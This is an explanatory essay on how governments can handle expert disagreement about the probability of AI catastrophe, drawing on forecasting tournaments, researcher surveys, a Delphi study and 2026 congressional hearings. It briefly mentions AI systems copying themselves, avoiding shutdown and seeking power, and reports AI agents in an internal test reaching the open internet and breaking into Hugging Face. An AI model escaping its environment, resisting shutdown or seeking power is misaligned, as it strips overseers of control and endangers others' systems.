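# How governments act on expert disagreement about AI risk

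## What policymakers need when experts disagree about AI risk

Researchers disagree about whether advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe or even human extinction, and their estimates of the chance differ by a factor of ten to more than a hundred. People in the field call such an estimate a p(doom), short for "probability of doom", though they define doom differently. Governments have to set research budgets and write rules for AI companies before researchers resolve this disagreement.

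*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a 2023 experiment in which 22 people in two groups debated for eight weeks. The "concerned" group, made up of AI specialists, ended with a median estimate of 20% that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The "sceptical" group, mainly superforecasters (generalists with a record of high accuracy in forecasting tournaments), ended with a median of 0.12%. A one in five chance would put AI near the top of a government's list of dangers, while a chance of about one in eight hundred would leave it competing with many others. A minister given both figures could back one group or split the difference at about 10%, but either choice is hard to defend without knowing why the estimates differ.

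### Why the estimates differ

Experts can disagree about AI risk because they define the harm differently, consider different time spans, interpret the same evidence differently, or handle what nobody knows in different ways.

Definitions matter more than one might expect. In this experiment, an existential catastrophe meant extinction or a collapse that kept the world's population below one million, or its yearly output below $1 trillion, for at least a million years. An AI disaster could kill most people alive without meeting this definition. The organisers also asked the same participants about other outcomes.

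| Outcome | Concerned median | Sceptical median | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction or unrecoverable collapse by 2100 | 20% | 0.12% | about 170 |
| Death of more than 60% of humanity within five years, before 2100 | 32% | 1% | 32 |
| Any of several bad outcomes (extinction, a halving of the population, very low well-being) before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% | about 5 |
| The same bad outcomes over the next thousand years | 40% | 30% | 1.3 |

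When the question is about mass death by 2100 instead of existential catastrophe, the difference between the groups' estimates shrinks from 170-fold to fivefold, without anyone changing their mind about AI. But the ratio overstates their agreement. In percentage points, the groups are further apart on mass death (31 points) than on existential catastrophe (20 points), and a government needs the percentage points to calculate expected losses.

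The bottom row of the table shows the effect of the time span. The concerned group placed nearly all the risk in this century, with medians of 35% before 2100, 3% for the following hundred years and 1% for the rest of the millennium. The sceptics' medians rose over the same periods, from 7.6% to 12% to 20%. (These are medians of separate answers, so they need not add up to the totals in the table.) Asked by what year they expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future, the concerned group gave a median of 2045 and the sceptics 2450. Part of the disagreement is therefore about when AI would become dangerous rather than whether it would, and a minister would plan very differently for a danger two decades away than for one four centuries away.

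People can also agree on a definition and a date and still read the evidence differently. The sceptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the fate of other species after humans arrived, such as the large mammals that died out on most continents. Both observations are sound, but the two groups disagree about which one applies to AI. *Why They Disagree* (2025) reached a compatible result by comparing the arguments of Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who puts the risk at effectively zero, with those of Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who puts it at 99%. Their dispute was mainly about how the technology will develop and whether humanity could recover from its failures, and had little to do with values. Governments may therefore have less room for compromise than they hope, because the bargaining that settles a clash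 of interests can't establish whose prediction is right.

Differences in familiarity with AI safety probably explain some of the disagreement. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found the least concern about catastrophe among those least familiar with the subject, although worried people may be more inclined to study it. Unfamiliarity does not explain the 2023 result. The median sceptic there spent 80 hours on the project, and Rosenberg and colleagues found that each group could summarise the other's arguments well, yet the sceptics' median moved only from 0.10% to 0.12%.

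Finally, the two groups differed in how they reasoned where evidence was lacking. The concerned participants were more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics doubted that such arguments help with forecasting.

### Randomness, ignorance and deep uncertainty

Risk analysts separate randomness from ignorance. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, explains the difference with a six-sided die of which a player has seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. Her uncertainty about which side will land face up comes from randomness, while her uncertainty about what is on the hidden sides comes from ignorance. If someone asks her how likely a star is, she may go by the sides she has seen and answer one in three. She could also answer that at least one side in six has a star, or that as many as four in six could, since only two are known to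 be blank. All three answers are correct, but a listener who hears only "one in three" won't know that half the die is hidden.

Most of the evidence needed to judge the risk of AI catastrophe is missing, because there is no history of repeated events to learn from. Lohn uses the two groups' medians at the start of the experiment, 25% and 0.1%, to show how far apart experts' estimates could be as a result. In the example, each expert divides one unit of judgement among support for catastrophe, support for no catastrophe, and ignorance. The probability of catastrophe is the support for it divided by the total support for either outcome. A sceptic might put 0.0005 on catastrophe, 0.4995 on no catastrophe and 0.5 on ignorance, which gives a probability of 0.1%. A concerned expert might put the same 0.0005 on catastrophe, but only 0.0015 on no catastrophe and 0.998 on ignorance, which gives 25%.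 The two agree about the case for catastrophe, but their probabilities differ by a factor of 250 because they disagree about how strong the case against it is. The example shows only what is possible, since nobody asked the participants to divide their judgement in this way, and Lohn thinks their stated arguments point to a real difference in support as well.

Analysts call a decision deeply uncertain when the parties to it do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model of the situation, the probabilities or the value of the outcomes. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor explain why the probability of an AI catastrophe is hard to estimate. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car accident from the records of similar drivers. Astronomers can estimate the chance of an asteroid impact large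 enough to threaten humanity, though they have never recorded one, because they have observed thousands of small impacts and have a physical theory that connects size to frequency. Forecasters of AI catastrophe have neither a comparable set of past events nor an accepted theory, so they rely on judgement.

### Likelihood and confidence

Likelihood is how probable a claim is, and confidence is how good the evidence behind that judgement is. Friedman and Zeckhauser, in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, give the example of an analyst who says that a candidate has a 50% chance of winning an election. She could give that same number after a rigorous study that found the race level, or without having looked at the race and with no reason to favour either candidate.

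Friedman and Zeckhauser divide confidence into the reliability of the available evidence, the range of reasonable opinion, and responsiveness to new information, meaning how far more study might move the estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor judge that forecasts of AI catastrophe rest on unreliable evidence and that reasonable opinion about them varies widely. Friedman and Zeckhauser argue in *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (2015) that responsiveness may matter most in practice, and it bears directly on whether a government should wait. The 2023 experiment is discouraging on this point. Its participants looked for questions that events would answer by 2030 and that would bring the two sides together, but one of the best they found would close the gap by only about 5% on average.

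Low confidence in a judgement can keep a government from acting even when its advisers feel sure. In 2007 Michael Hayden, then director of the CIA, briefed President George W. Bush on a suspected nuclear reactor at al-Kibar in Syria. By Hayden's account, he had no doubt the reactor was part of a weapons programme, but his analysts could not find the other parts such a programme would need, so he could give the judgement only low confidence. Bush replied that his policy of preemption required an imminent threat, and that the United States would not strike.

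People outside government also seem to make this distinction fairly naturally. *Two Dimensions of Subjective Uncertainty* describes experiments in which participants completed sentences. They tended to write about what someone knew when the opening mentioned confidence, and about chance when it mentioned likelihood.

### When a measure is worth its cost

A probability becomes useful to a minister when there is something to compare it with. Take a measure that costs C and removes a share r of a possible loss L, and let p be the probability of the catastrophe. Without the measure, the expected loss is pL. With it, the government pays C for certain and still expects to lose p(1 − r)L. The measure is worth taking when its cost is smaller than the expected saving, prL, or in other words when

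p > C / (rL)

The right-hand side is the decision threshold, the probability above which the measure is worth its cost.

Disagreement about p matters for a decision only when the estimates fall on both sides of the threshold. In an invented example, the loss is £10 trillion. A scheme that makes AI companies report accidents costs £10 million and would remove 1% of the loss, or £100 billion, so its threshold is 0.01%. Both groups' estimates are above that, the sceptics' by a factor of twelve, so the minister can go ahead without finding out who is right. A halt to some kinds of AI development costs £50 billion and would remove 10% of the loss, or £1 trillion, so its threshold is 5%. The halt is worth the money if the concerned group's estimate of 20% is right but not if the sceptics' 0.12% is, so the minister's choice depends on the number the experts disagree about.

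Economists have found a similar split with fuller models. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), by Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner, models when a benevolent planner should allow the development of AI powerful enough to raise economic growth to 30% a year. If the danger is a single risk of extinction at the moment AI takes over, the planner in their baseline should allow it only when that risk is below 0.28%, a threshold that lies between the two groups' estimates. They also find that if nobody can stop AI, society should be willing to give up at least 10% of consumption every year for safety, even on LeCun's very low estimates. This second result assumes that the spending removes the risk entirely, so r equals one.

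How well spending reduces AI risk deserves as much argument as how large the risk is. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) multiplies three factors to get the ratio of safety spending to consumption: how effective the spending is, how large the risk is, and how much people value their remaining lives. As a rough calculation, Jones supposes that 1% more spending cuts the risk by 0.01%, that the risk over two decades is 1%, and that an average American's remaining life is worth 180 times a year's consumption. Safety spending would then be 1.8% of consumption. Replacing his 1% risk with the two groups' medians gives about 0.2% and 36%. This is only an illustration, because the groups' estimates cover a different period from his, but even the sceptical figure would come to tens of billions of dollars a year in the United States. All these figures depend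 on the assumed effectiveness, which Jones can only call plausible. In his fuller model, most cases where spending is not worthwhile are ones where the risk is low and the money does little to reduce it.

His main calculation also leaves future generations out of the loss, L. Including them makes L much larger and pushes the threshold for almost any effective measure towards zero, so two governments with the same p and r could still reach opposite decisions if only one of them counts future generations.

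The formula doesn't account for confidence, so a 5% estimate based on long records and a 5% estimate based on a guess give the same answer. Friedman and Zeckhauser note that most decision theorists see nothing wrong with that. Many citizens object, though, because they expect a government that imposes burdens on people to show concrete grounds for doing so, which is roughly the position Bush took over Syria. An official could accept the concerned group's 20% as the best available guess and still refuse to halt anything on that basis.

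The formula also gives no guidance on when to decide, and a government can usually delay a decision in the hope of learning more. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the resulting problem the "evidence dilemma". A government that acts early has to rely on weak evidence and may entrench measures that do not work, but if it waits for conclusive data, it may act too late to prevent serious harm.

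Public bodies and their advisers have handled this kind of disagreement in four ways. Some pool the estimates, combining several people's probabilities into one number by a fixed rule. Intelligence agencies and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) use graded language, with set terms for how likely a claim is and how much confidence it deserves. The British government and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) have drawn up small sets of contrasting scenarios, usually without probabilities, that officials can use to test a policy. Others do not settle on a probability and look for policies that would do acceptably well whichever group of experts turns out to be right.

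## How far apart the estimates are, from the 2022 tournament to the 2026 expert panel

The medians of 20% and 0.12% in the previous section came from two groups of eleven people, whom the organisers had picked because they disagreed. Larger studies give a better idea of how far apart experts usually are, but they define catastrophe differently, which accounts for much of the gap between their headline figures.

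### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. It asked 89 experts and 80 superforecasters to answer 172 questions on subjects including AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and climate change. The institute's research director gave a reason for the exercise in an 80,000 Hours podcast interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. He said that people at congressional hearings and policy workshops assume the risks are big enough to matter but rarely state the estimate they are starting from.

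The superforecasters had built their record on questions about world politics. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), earlier research found that they kept performing well for several years, but those questions usually had answers within two years. Because nobody can score a forecast about 2100 for a long time, the organisers paid bonuses for persuasive written reasons and for accurate predictions of other people's forecasts, both of which they could measure immediately. The tournament had four stages, and participants could revise their estimates as they read and criticised each other's reasoning.

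In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert put the chance of a global catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 20%, and the median superforecaster put it at 9%. A catastrophe meant an event that kills more than 10% of people within five years. For human extinction, the medians were 6% and 1%. The two groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war. The experts' median for extinction caused by AI was about 3%, roughly eight times the superforecasters' 0.38%. The superforecasters also thought the danger was some way off. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* gives their median forecasts for 2030 as one in 10,000 for an AI catastrophe and one in a million for extinction.

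Individual answers varied by far more than a factor of eight. Leaving out seven people who answered exactly zero, the participant at the 5th percentile put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at about one in a million, and the one at the 95th percentile put it at 37%. A minister could have inferred little about a person's estimate from whether that person was an expert or a superforecaster.

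*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that after four months of discussion, and despite incentives to share their best arguments, neither side had materially changed the other's views. The format may partly explain this. Some participants later complained that they had to argue with strangers in written comment threads, and one remembered often waiting more than a week for a reply. Among the experts, 51% dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, so the experts who stayed may have been unusually committed to their views.

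The experts were not a neutral sample either. About 42% of them had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Many members of that movement regard AI as one of the gravest dangers to humanity. People who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates for engineered diseases and nuclear weapons, so some of the disagreement about AI may come from how dangerous people think the world is in general. The participants most and least worried about AI agreed surprisingly well on 45 questions about the nearer future, which makes it hard to find an early event that would show one side to be wrong.

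### How its early forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's questions had answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compares those answers with the forecasts. Both groups had underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probability each group had given to the actual outcome on four measures.

| AI result | Experts | Superforecasters |
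|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts were less surprised by AI than the superforecasters were, but the two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, and the experts more so. The experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50.

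The participants who forecast the near future best did not agree about the distant future. The correlations between a participant's accuracy and their estimates of long-term risk were all close to zero. The results therefore do not show that ministers should trust the experts for foreseeing AI progress or the superforecasters for their record.

Such scores are also limited evidence of who is right about the risk. Individual participants failed to beat a simple rule of predicting that nothing would change, partly because many of the questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen. Someone who always predicts no catastrophe will score well every year until one happens, even if they have underestimated the risk.

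The errors about AI still count against one of the sceptics' main reasons for calm, their expectation that the world usually changes slowly. Superforecasters seem to have learned from these errors. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that by the spring of 2026 they expected faster progress than experts did on one benchmark that measures how long a task AI can complete. But the institute's second experiment shows that expecting faster progress need not mean expecting a catastrophe.

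### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried experts

The institute ran that experiment in April and May 2023 as an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagreed worked together to find out why. It produced the 20% and 0.12% estimates in the previous section. Nine of the eleven sceptics were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The concerned group also had eleven members, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, and by other people in the effective altruism community. The participants read background material, debated online and held video calls. The median concerned participant spent 31 hours on this, and the median sceptic spent 80.

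The 25% and 0.1% that Lohn and other writers quote are the medians from before the debate. By the end, the gap had narrowed by about a fifth, from 24.9 to 19.9 percentage points, and nearly all of the movement came from the concerned side. Argument accounts for only part of this change. Forecasting Research Institute staff report that, of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because AI risk had begun to get attention from politicians and the public after GPT-4 was released. The peer-reviewed version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg and Karger, 2025), accordingly presents the project as a test of the method's limits.

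The ratio of nearly 170 between the groups overstates how far experts and superforecasters differ in general, because the collaboration, a follow-up to the tournament, deliberately recruited people with opposing views. In the tournament, the ratio for extinction was eight. The collaboration also used a slightly broader outcome than extinction, which included a permanent collapse of civilisation.

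The participants spent much of their time looking for cruxes, questions whose answers by 2030 would change their minds about AI risk by 2100. The best crux for both sides was whether METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Concerned participants would worry less if several more years of progress produced no such finding. The sceptics said a real demonstration of such abilities would make them more concerned.

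Even the answer to this question would close only about 5% of the gap on average. Mathematically, a small change is to be expected, because a consistent forecaster's estimate is already the average of what she would believe after each possible answer, weighted by how likely she thinks each answer is. If two people both expected a test to bring them together, they would already disagree less. In the institute's example, a concerned person at 25% finds a question with a 20% chance of a reassuring answer. That answer would lower her estimate to 6.2% and the other would raise it to 29.7%, so the weighted average is still 25%. For a sceptic at 1%, an alarming answer with a 20% chance might raise the estimate to 3.4%, and its absence might lower it to 0.4%. By the institute's measure, questions like these are among the more informative ones.

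The groups also wanted different evidence. The concerned participants cared most about progress in alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. The sceptics cared about new lethal technologies and about AI systems caught seeking power in harmful ways. Neither group expected to learn much from AI's economic effects over the next few years, although much of the public debate is about them.

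The sceptics and the concerned group also agreed that powerful AI was likely to arrive. The sceptics gave a median probability of 90% that AI would outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100, and the concerned group gave 88%. They disagreed about how long AI would then take to far surpass humans in everything, how often it would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill every human being, and how well society would respond. A sceptic can therefore accept that AI has progressed faster than expected and keep the same estimate of the risk.

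Readers of the institute's summary drew opposite lessons from the deadlock. One, a superforecaster, thought that a long argument about the future is probably weak if it fails to persuade careful people with good forecasting records. Others replied that the organisers had chosen these people for their low estimates, and that their records came from political questions with answers a few months away. In the accuracy check, records on near-term questions had no connection with views on long-term risk, which strengthens the second objection.

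### How the wording changes the answer

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 survey that avoided picking participants by hand by contacting researchers who had published at six leading AI venues in 2022. About 15% replied, or 2,778 people. The survey is one of a series by the research group AI Impacts. To test the effect of wording, each participant was randomly assigned one of three questions about human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment".

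| Cause and period in the question | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances, no time limit | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI, no time limit | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |

The second row describes one way the first could happen, so it can't be more likely, yet its median is twice as high. Each person answered only one version, so no individual contradicted themselves. Perhaps people find a catastrophe more believable when the question names a cause. But the difference between the means is much smaller, and people tend to answer in round numbers, so the jump from 5% to 10% may exaggerate the effect.

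The wording mattered far more for questions about timing. The researchers' combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2047. When the question was about every occupation instead, the 50% date was 2116, even though an occupation is mostly a set of tasks. Researchers asked when the chance would reach a given level put the 50% date for tasks 17 years away, while those asked for the probability in set years put it 34 years away. An official who asks whether a danger will arrive in the next budget period or the next generation could get either answer from the same profession.

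The most extreme effect comes from a related study of college graduates by the tournament's organisers. Graduates asked for a percentage gave a median chance of extinction of 5%. A second group first saw the chances of rare events, such as dying from a lightning strike, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their median was about 750,000 times lower. If AI researchers reacted the same way, the 5% in the surveys would mean very little.

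Grace, in *FAQ*, thinks that researchers who answered 5% probably do not believe the chance is tiny. She argues that researchers who believed it was one in a million could have entered 0% or 1%, and it is hard to see why they would choose 5%. Many also gave much higher answers, which are hard to interpret as clumsy ways of expressing a tiny number. Researchers who had thought a lot about the subject gave estimates similar to or somewhat higher than other researchers' estimates, although they had presumably seen more examples of rare events. These are good reasons to doubt that the true median is tiny. But nobody has repeated the odds experiment with AI researchers, so the size of the effect on them is unknown.

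The estimates also depend on who answers. Grace found the same 5% median among researchers who had thought little or not at all about the social effects of very capable AI, so worried volunteers are unlikely to have produced that result. In contrast, when organisers at Harvard asked people who had chosen to attend an event on the subject, the median before the event was between 40% and 60%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). Their question was slightly different and came more than two years later, but the self-selected audience probably explains much of the gap.

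The estimate also depends on which average is used. The first question in the table has a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, because a minority of researchers gave very high answers. Either number could truthfully be presented to a minister as what AI researchers think. In October 2025, Grace wrote that AI Impacts had also run a 2024 edition of the survey but had not yet released its results.

### The expert panel of 2026

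The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute started in June 2025, puts new questions to mostly the same people every few weeks or months. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) surveyed 277 experts (computer scientists, economists, people from industry and researchers at policy think tanks), 58 superforecasters and about a thousand members of the public. Experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the early surveys, which is enough for considered answers but far less than the 80 hours the sceptics spent on the collaboration.

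Wave 9, from May and June 2026, covered catastrophes. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the chance that AI would directly cause the death of more than 10% of people within five years, under two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid scenario it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

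| Median expert's chance of an AI catastrophe | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% |

In the rapid scenario, the experts attributed about two-thirds of the total risk of global catastrophe this century to AI, and in the slow one, about 30%. Optimists and pessimists agreed that fast progress is more dangerous because it leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would grow large enough to kill a tenth of humanity, since some expected smaller accidents to frighten governments into acting first.

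The panel also considered a much smaller disaster, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The median expert thought there was a 62% chance of this by 2050. The median superforecaster put it at 70%, although superforecasters are usually less worried than experts. The public's median was 35%.

These are medians, and the individual answers behind them can vary widely. On a LEAP question about whether AI would solve or help to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous problems in mathematics, the middle half of the experts gave answers from 30% to 81%, even though mathematics is easier to forecast than the end of civilisation. In the AI Impacts survey, where the median for extinction or similar was 5%, the middle half of the answers covered 19 percentage points, which is more than a change in the panel's median from 2% to 10%.

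The table's figures of 10% and 2% are conditional forecasts of how likely a catastrophe is if AI progress turns out to be rapid or slow. A government cannot infer from them that slowing AI down would cut the risk from 10% to 2%, because worlds with slow progress may also differ in other ways. For instance, progress might be slow because governments regulated AI strictly, and the regulation might be what made AI safe.

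An invented example shows how large this problem could be. Suppose the speed of progress has no effect on the risk, which is 1% where rules are strict and 11% where they are weak, and that strict rules exist in nine in ten slow worlds but only one in ten rapid worlds. The risk is then 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 11% = 2% in slow worlds and 0.1 × 1% + 0.9 × 11% = 10% in rapid worlds. These match the panel's figures for 2100, yet in this example slowing progress without changing the rules would not reduce the risk. The experts' reasons suggest that they do think speed matters, and the institute says only that the scenarios allow it to "partially identify" the added risk.

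It is also hard to turn the two scenarios into one overall figure. *Introducing LEAP* at first reported that experts gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance and the slow one 28%. The institute later corrected this to say that the numbers were the shares of panellists whom experts expected to choose each scenario, not the probabilities that the scenarios would happen.

### What counts as a catastrophe

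*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), another large study, appeared a month after Wave 9 and could give readers a far more alarming picture. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The study involved 272 experts and ran in three rounds between September and November 2025. The experts considered 24 risks, from loss of privacy to AI-assisted weapons, and divided 100 points among five levels of harm from "negligible" to "catastrophic".

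The experts thought 18 of the 24 risks each had at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years if governments and companies carry on as they are. The highest estimate was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities. Even with practical, cost-effective countermeasures, they put every risk above 5%. The median expert on the LEAP panel, by contrast, put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 1% or less.

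The two studies define "catastrophe" very differently. In the LEAP survey, it means an event that kills more than a tenth of humanity, or over 800 million people. In the Delphi study, one million deaths or a financial loss of $100 billion was enough. The scale published by MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the Delphi study, also includes harms that are hard to count, such as the global collapse of democracy.

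| Study | Outcome | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 tournament | Human extinction caused by AI | By 2100 | Medians of about 3% (experts) and 0.38% (superforecasters) |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | Within 100 years | Median 5%, mean 14.4% |
| LEAP, 2026 | AI kills more than 10% of people within five years | By 2030 | Median 0.08% (slow progress) or 1% (rapid) |
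| LEAP, 2026 | AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | By 2050 | Medians of 62% (experts) and 70% (superforecasters) |
| MIT Delphi, 2025 | More than a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or comparable harm | By late 2030 | Mean of 21.5% for the highest-rated risk |

Both recent studies use a $100 billion threshold, but MIT's Delphi study uses it to define a catastrophe, while LEAP uses it for its smaller harm event. The LEAP experts gave that event a 62% chance of happening by 2050 and, if it happens at all, a one in four chance of happening by 2031. Multiplying the two gives a rough estimate of 16% by 2031, which is close to the Delphi study's figures for its most serious risks. The highest Delphi figure looks 20 to 270 times too high only when compared with LEAP's estimates for its stricter definition of catastrophe.

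The match is only approximate. Fifty deaths would satisfy LEAP's definition but not MIT's, while the collapse of democracy would satisfy MIT's but not necessarily LEAP's. Saeri and colleagues also report means, and a mean can be three times the median of the same answers, as in the AI Impacts survey. Between 34 and 163 experts rated each risk. They rated only the risks they knew about, and people who specialise in a danger may take it more seriously. Each percentage is for one risk out of 24. The researchers did not ask how likely it was that at least one of them would lead to catastrophe, and the figures can't simply be added up because a single disaster could count under several headings.

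How much alarm the Delphi figures justify therefore depends on the kind of harm behind them. The FBI recorded nearly $21 billion in losses from cybercrime in 2025, and the median LEAP expert expected $46 billion in 2031 even with slow AI progress. Five years of such losses would total well over $100 billion, although AI would cause only part of them. Saeri and colleagues argue that many risk-management frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable, and they cite safety guidelines for dams. But a dam failure that might kill thousands of people is a poor comparison for a financial loss spread over the whole world. A ministry would have to know how much of the 10% came from deadly catastrophes and how much from financial ones before it could compare the risk with the cost of a measure.

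### What the wording leaves unexplained

Differences in definitions explain most of the variation between the studies, but not the disagreement among people who answer the same question. In the tournament, everyone had the same definition of extinction and the same deadline, and the answers still ranged from one in a million to more than one in three. The disagreement is greatest for the worst outcomes. Experts and superforecasters give similar estimates for an AI accident that kills 50 people, and the Delphi experts likewise differed most over the probability of catastrophic harm. Forecasters have few past events on which to base their estimates of extreme cases.

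More debate is unlikely to settle the disagreement soon. Four months of argument in 2022 changed few minds, and eight weeks of closer collaboration in 2023 left four-fifths of the gap. Many more of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom accepts that artificial general intelligence exists. The experts put the chance of that at 9% and the superforecasters at 1%. The answers may show who understands the pace of AI better, but they will be much weaker evidence about what happens after AI surpasses humans, which is where the two sides in the collaboration disagreed.

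However, very different estimates do not always lead to different advice. Several of the sceptics considered their own estimates worryingly high. One wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and another saw no reason for policy to differ between a 1% and a 25% chance that most of humanity would die, because both were far too high. That reasoning is correct for measures that even a 1% risk would justify.

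## The demand for a single probability and the case against using one

On 6 December 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader of the US Senate, opened a meeting on the long-term risks of AI by asking everyone there for their p(doom). *Statements From The Eighth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence*, from Schumer's office, lists guests including a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, and the head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has warned about extinction from AI for years. One participant told Axios that it was "kind of surreal", and that answers varied widely and some people declined to give one (*What to know about the last Senate AI forums of this year*, 2023). Schumer would not give a figure of his own.

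Schumer had told the guests, in *Senator Schumer Opening Statement* (2023), that he wanted to discuss the risks in "concrete and sober terms" and consider what guardrails, if any, the country needed. The question about p(doom) seems to have served mainly as a poll of the room. Schumer told reporters that some people were less worried than he had expected. His colleague Mike Rounds spoke of "five or six" bills but named none, and Axios described the senators' plans for guardrails as vague. The first point of agreement in *Senator Schumer Closing Statement* (2023) was that AI promises great benefits and also poses immediate and long-term risks, which someone who put p(doom) at 1% and someone who put it at 90% could both accept.

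Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American competition and consumer law, called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. That is close to the concerned group's 20% in the 2023 experiment, so listeners who heard only her number would probably have misjudged her attitude.

### The figures of autumn 2026

The figures reached a much larger audience in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Reuters' *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules* (2026) reports that his former colleague Evan Hubinger agreed and put the chance at more than 10% within ten years. CBS News' headline, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026), gave Hubinger's percentage without his ten-year limit.

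Witnesses gave more figures at two public hearings. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting group, gave his to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September and published it in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026). Coxon and Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, testified to the New York City Council on 5 October. *It’s ‘more likely than not’ humanity loses control* (Gioino, 2026) reports their estimates.

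| Speaker | Event | Chance | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | AI kills all humans | More than 10% | Within ten years |
| Turner | AI takeover | Roughly one in three | None reported |
| Coxon | Humanity loses control of AI, "on the current path" | More likely than not | None reported |
| Kokotajlo | AI companies automate the whole of AI research | About 50% | By the end of 2028 |

One person could hold all four views without contradiction, because each is about a different event. A council member who heard "one in three" and "more likely than not" on the same morning could not tell whether Turner and Coxon disagreed. Stan (2026), in *‘More likely than not that humanity loses control’*, reports that staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta also testified, and that none could give a number for the worst case.

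Members of Congress responded to the warnings with several proposals, according to *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026). One is promoting a bill to make developers build a "kill switch" into AI systems, two others plan a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence, and a senator suggests a special committee. These measures differ greatly in cost, and a figure of "more than 10%" does not by itself favour one over another. House leaders showed no sign of urgency, with four working days left before the elections. A senior Democrat on one committee told Solender anonymously that people who bring extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility.

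It is hard to find a decision that depended on the size of any of these figures. President Trump signed an agreement with AI companies on voluntary safety steps in late September, but he had dismissed fears about AI as a "hoax" (Izaguirre, 2026, *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council*). The New York City Council's speaker had already proposed the package of AI bills that members met to discuss. Lawmakers also had a more concrete reason for alarm after AI agents in an internal OpenAI test reached the open internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

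### Narayanan and Kapoor's argument

Narayanan and Kapoor had set out the case against using such figures in July 2024, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They start from the principle that a state should not limit people's freedom because of a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject. If a ministry bans the release of open AI models, which anyone can download and modify, some people and companies lose a great deal, and the ministry owes them a reason they can examine. Narayanan and Kapoor do not object to forecasting as research, or to companies using forecasts for their own decisions.

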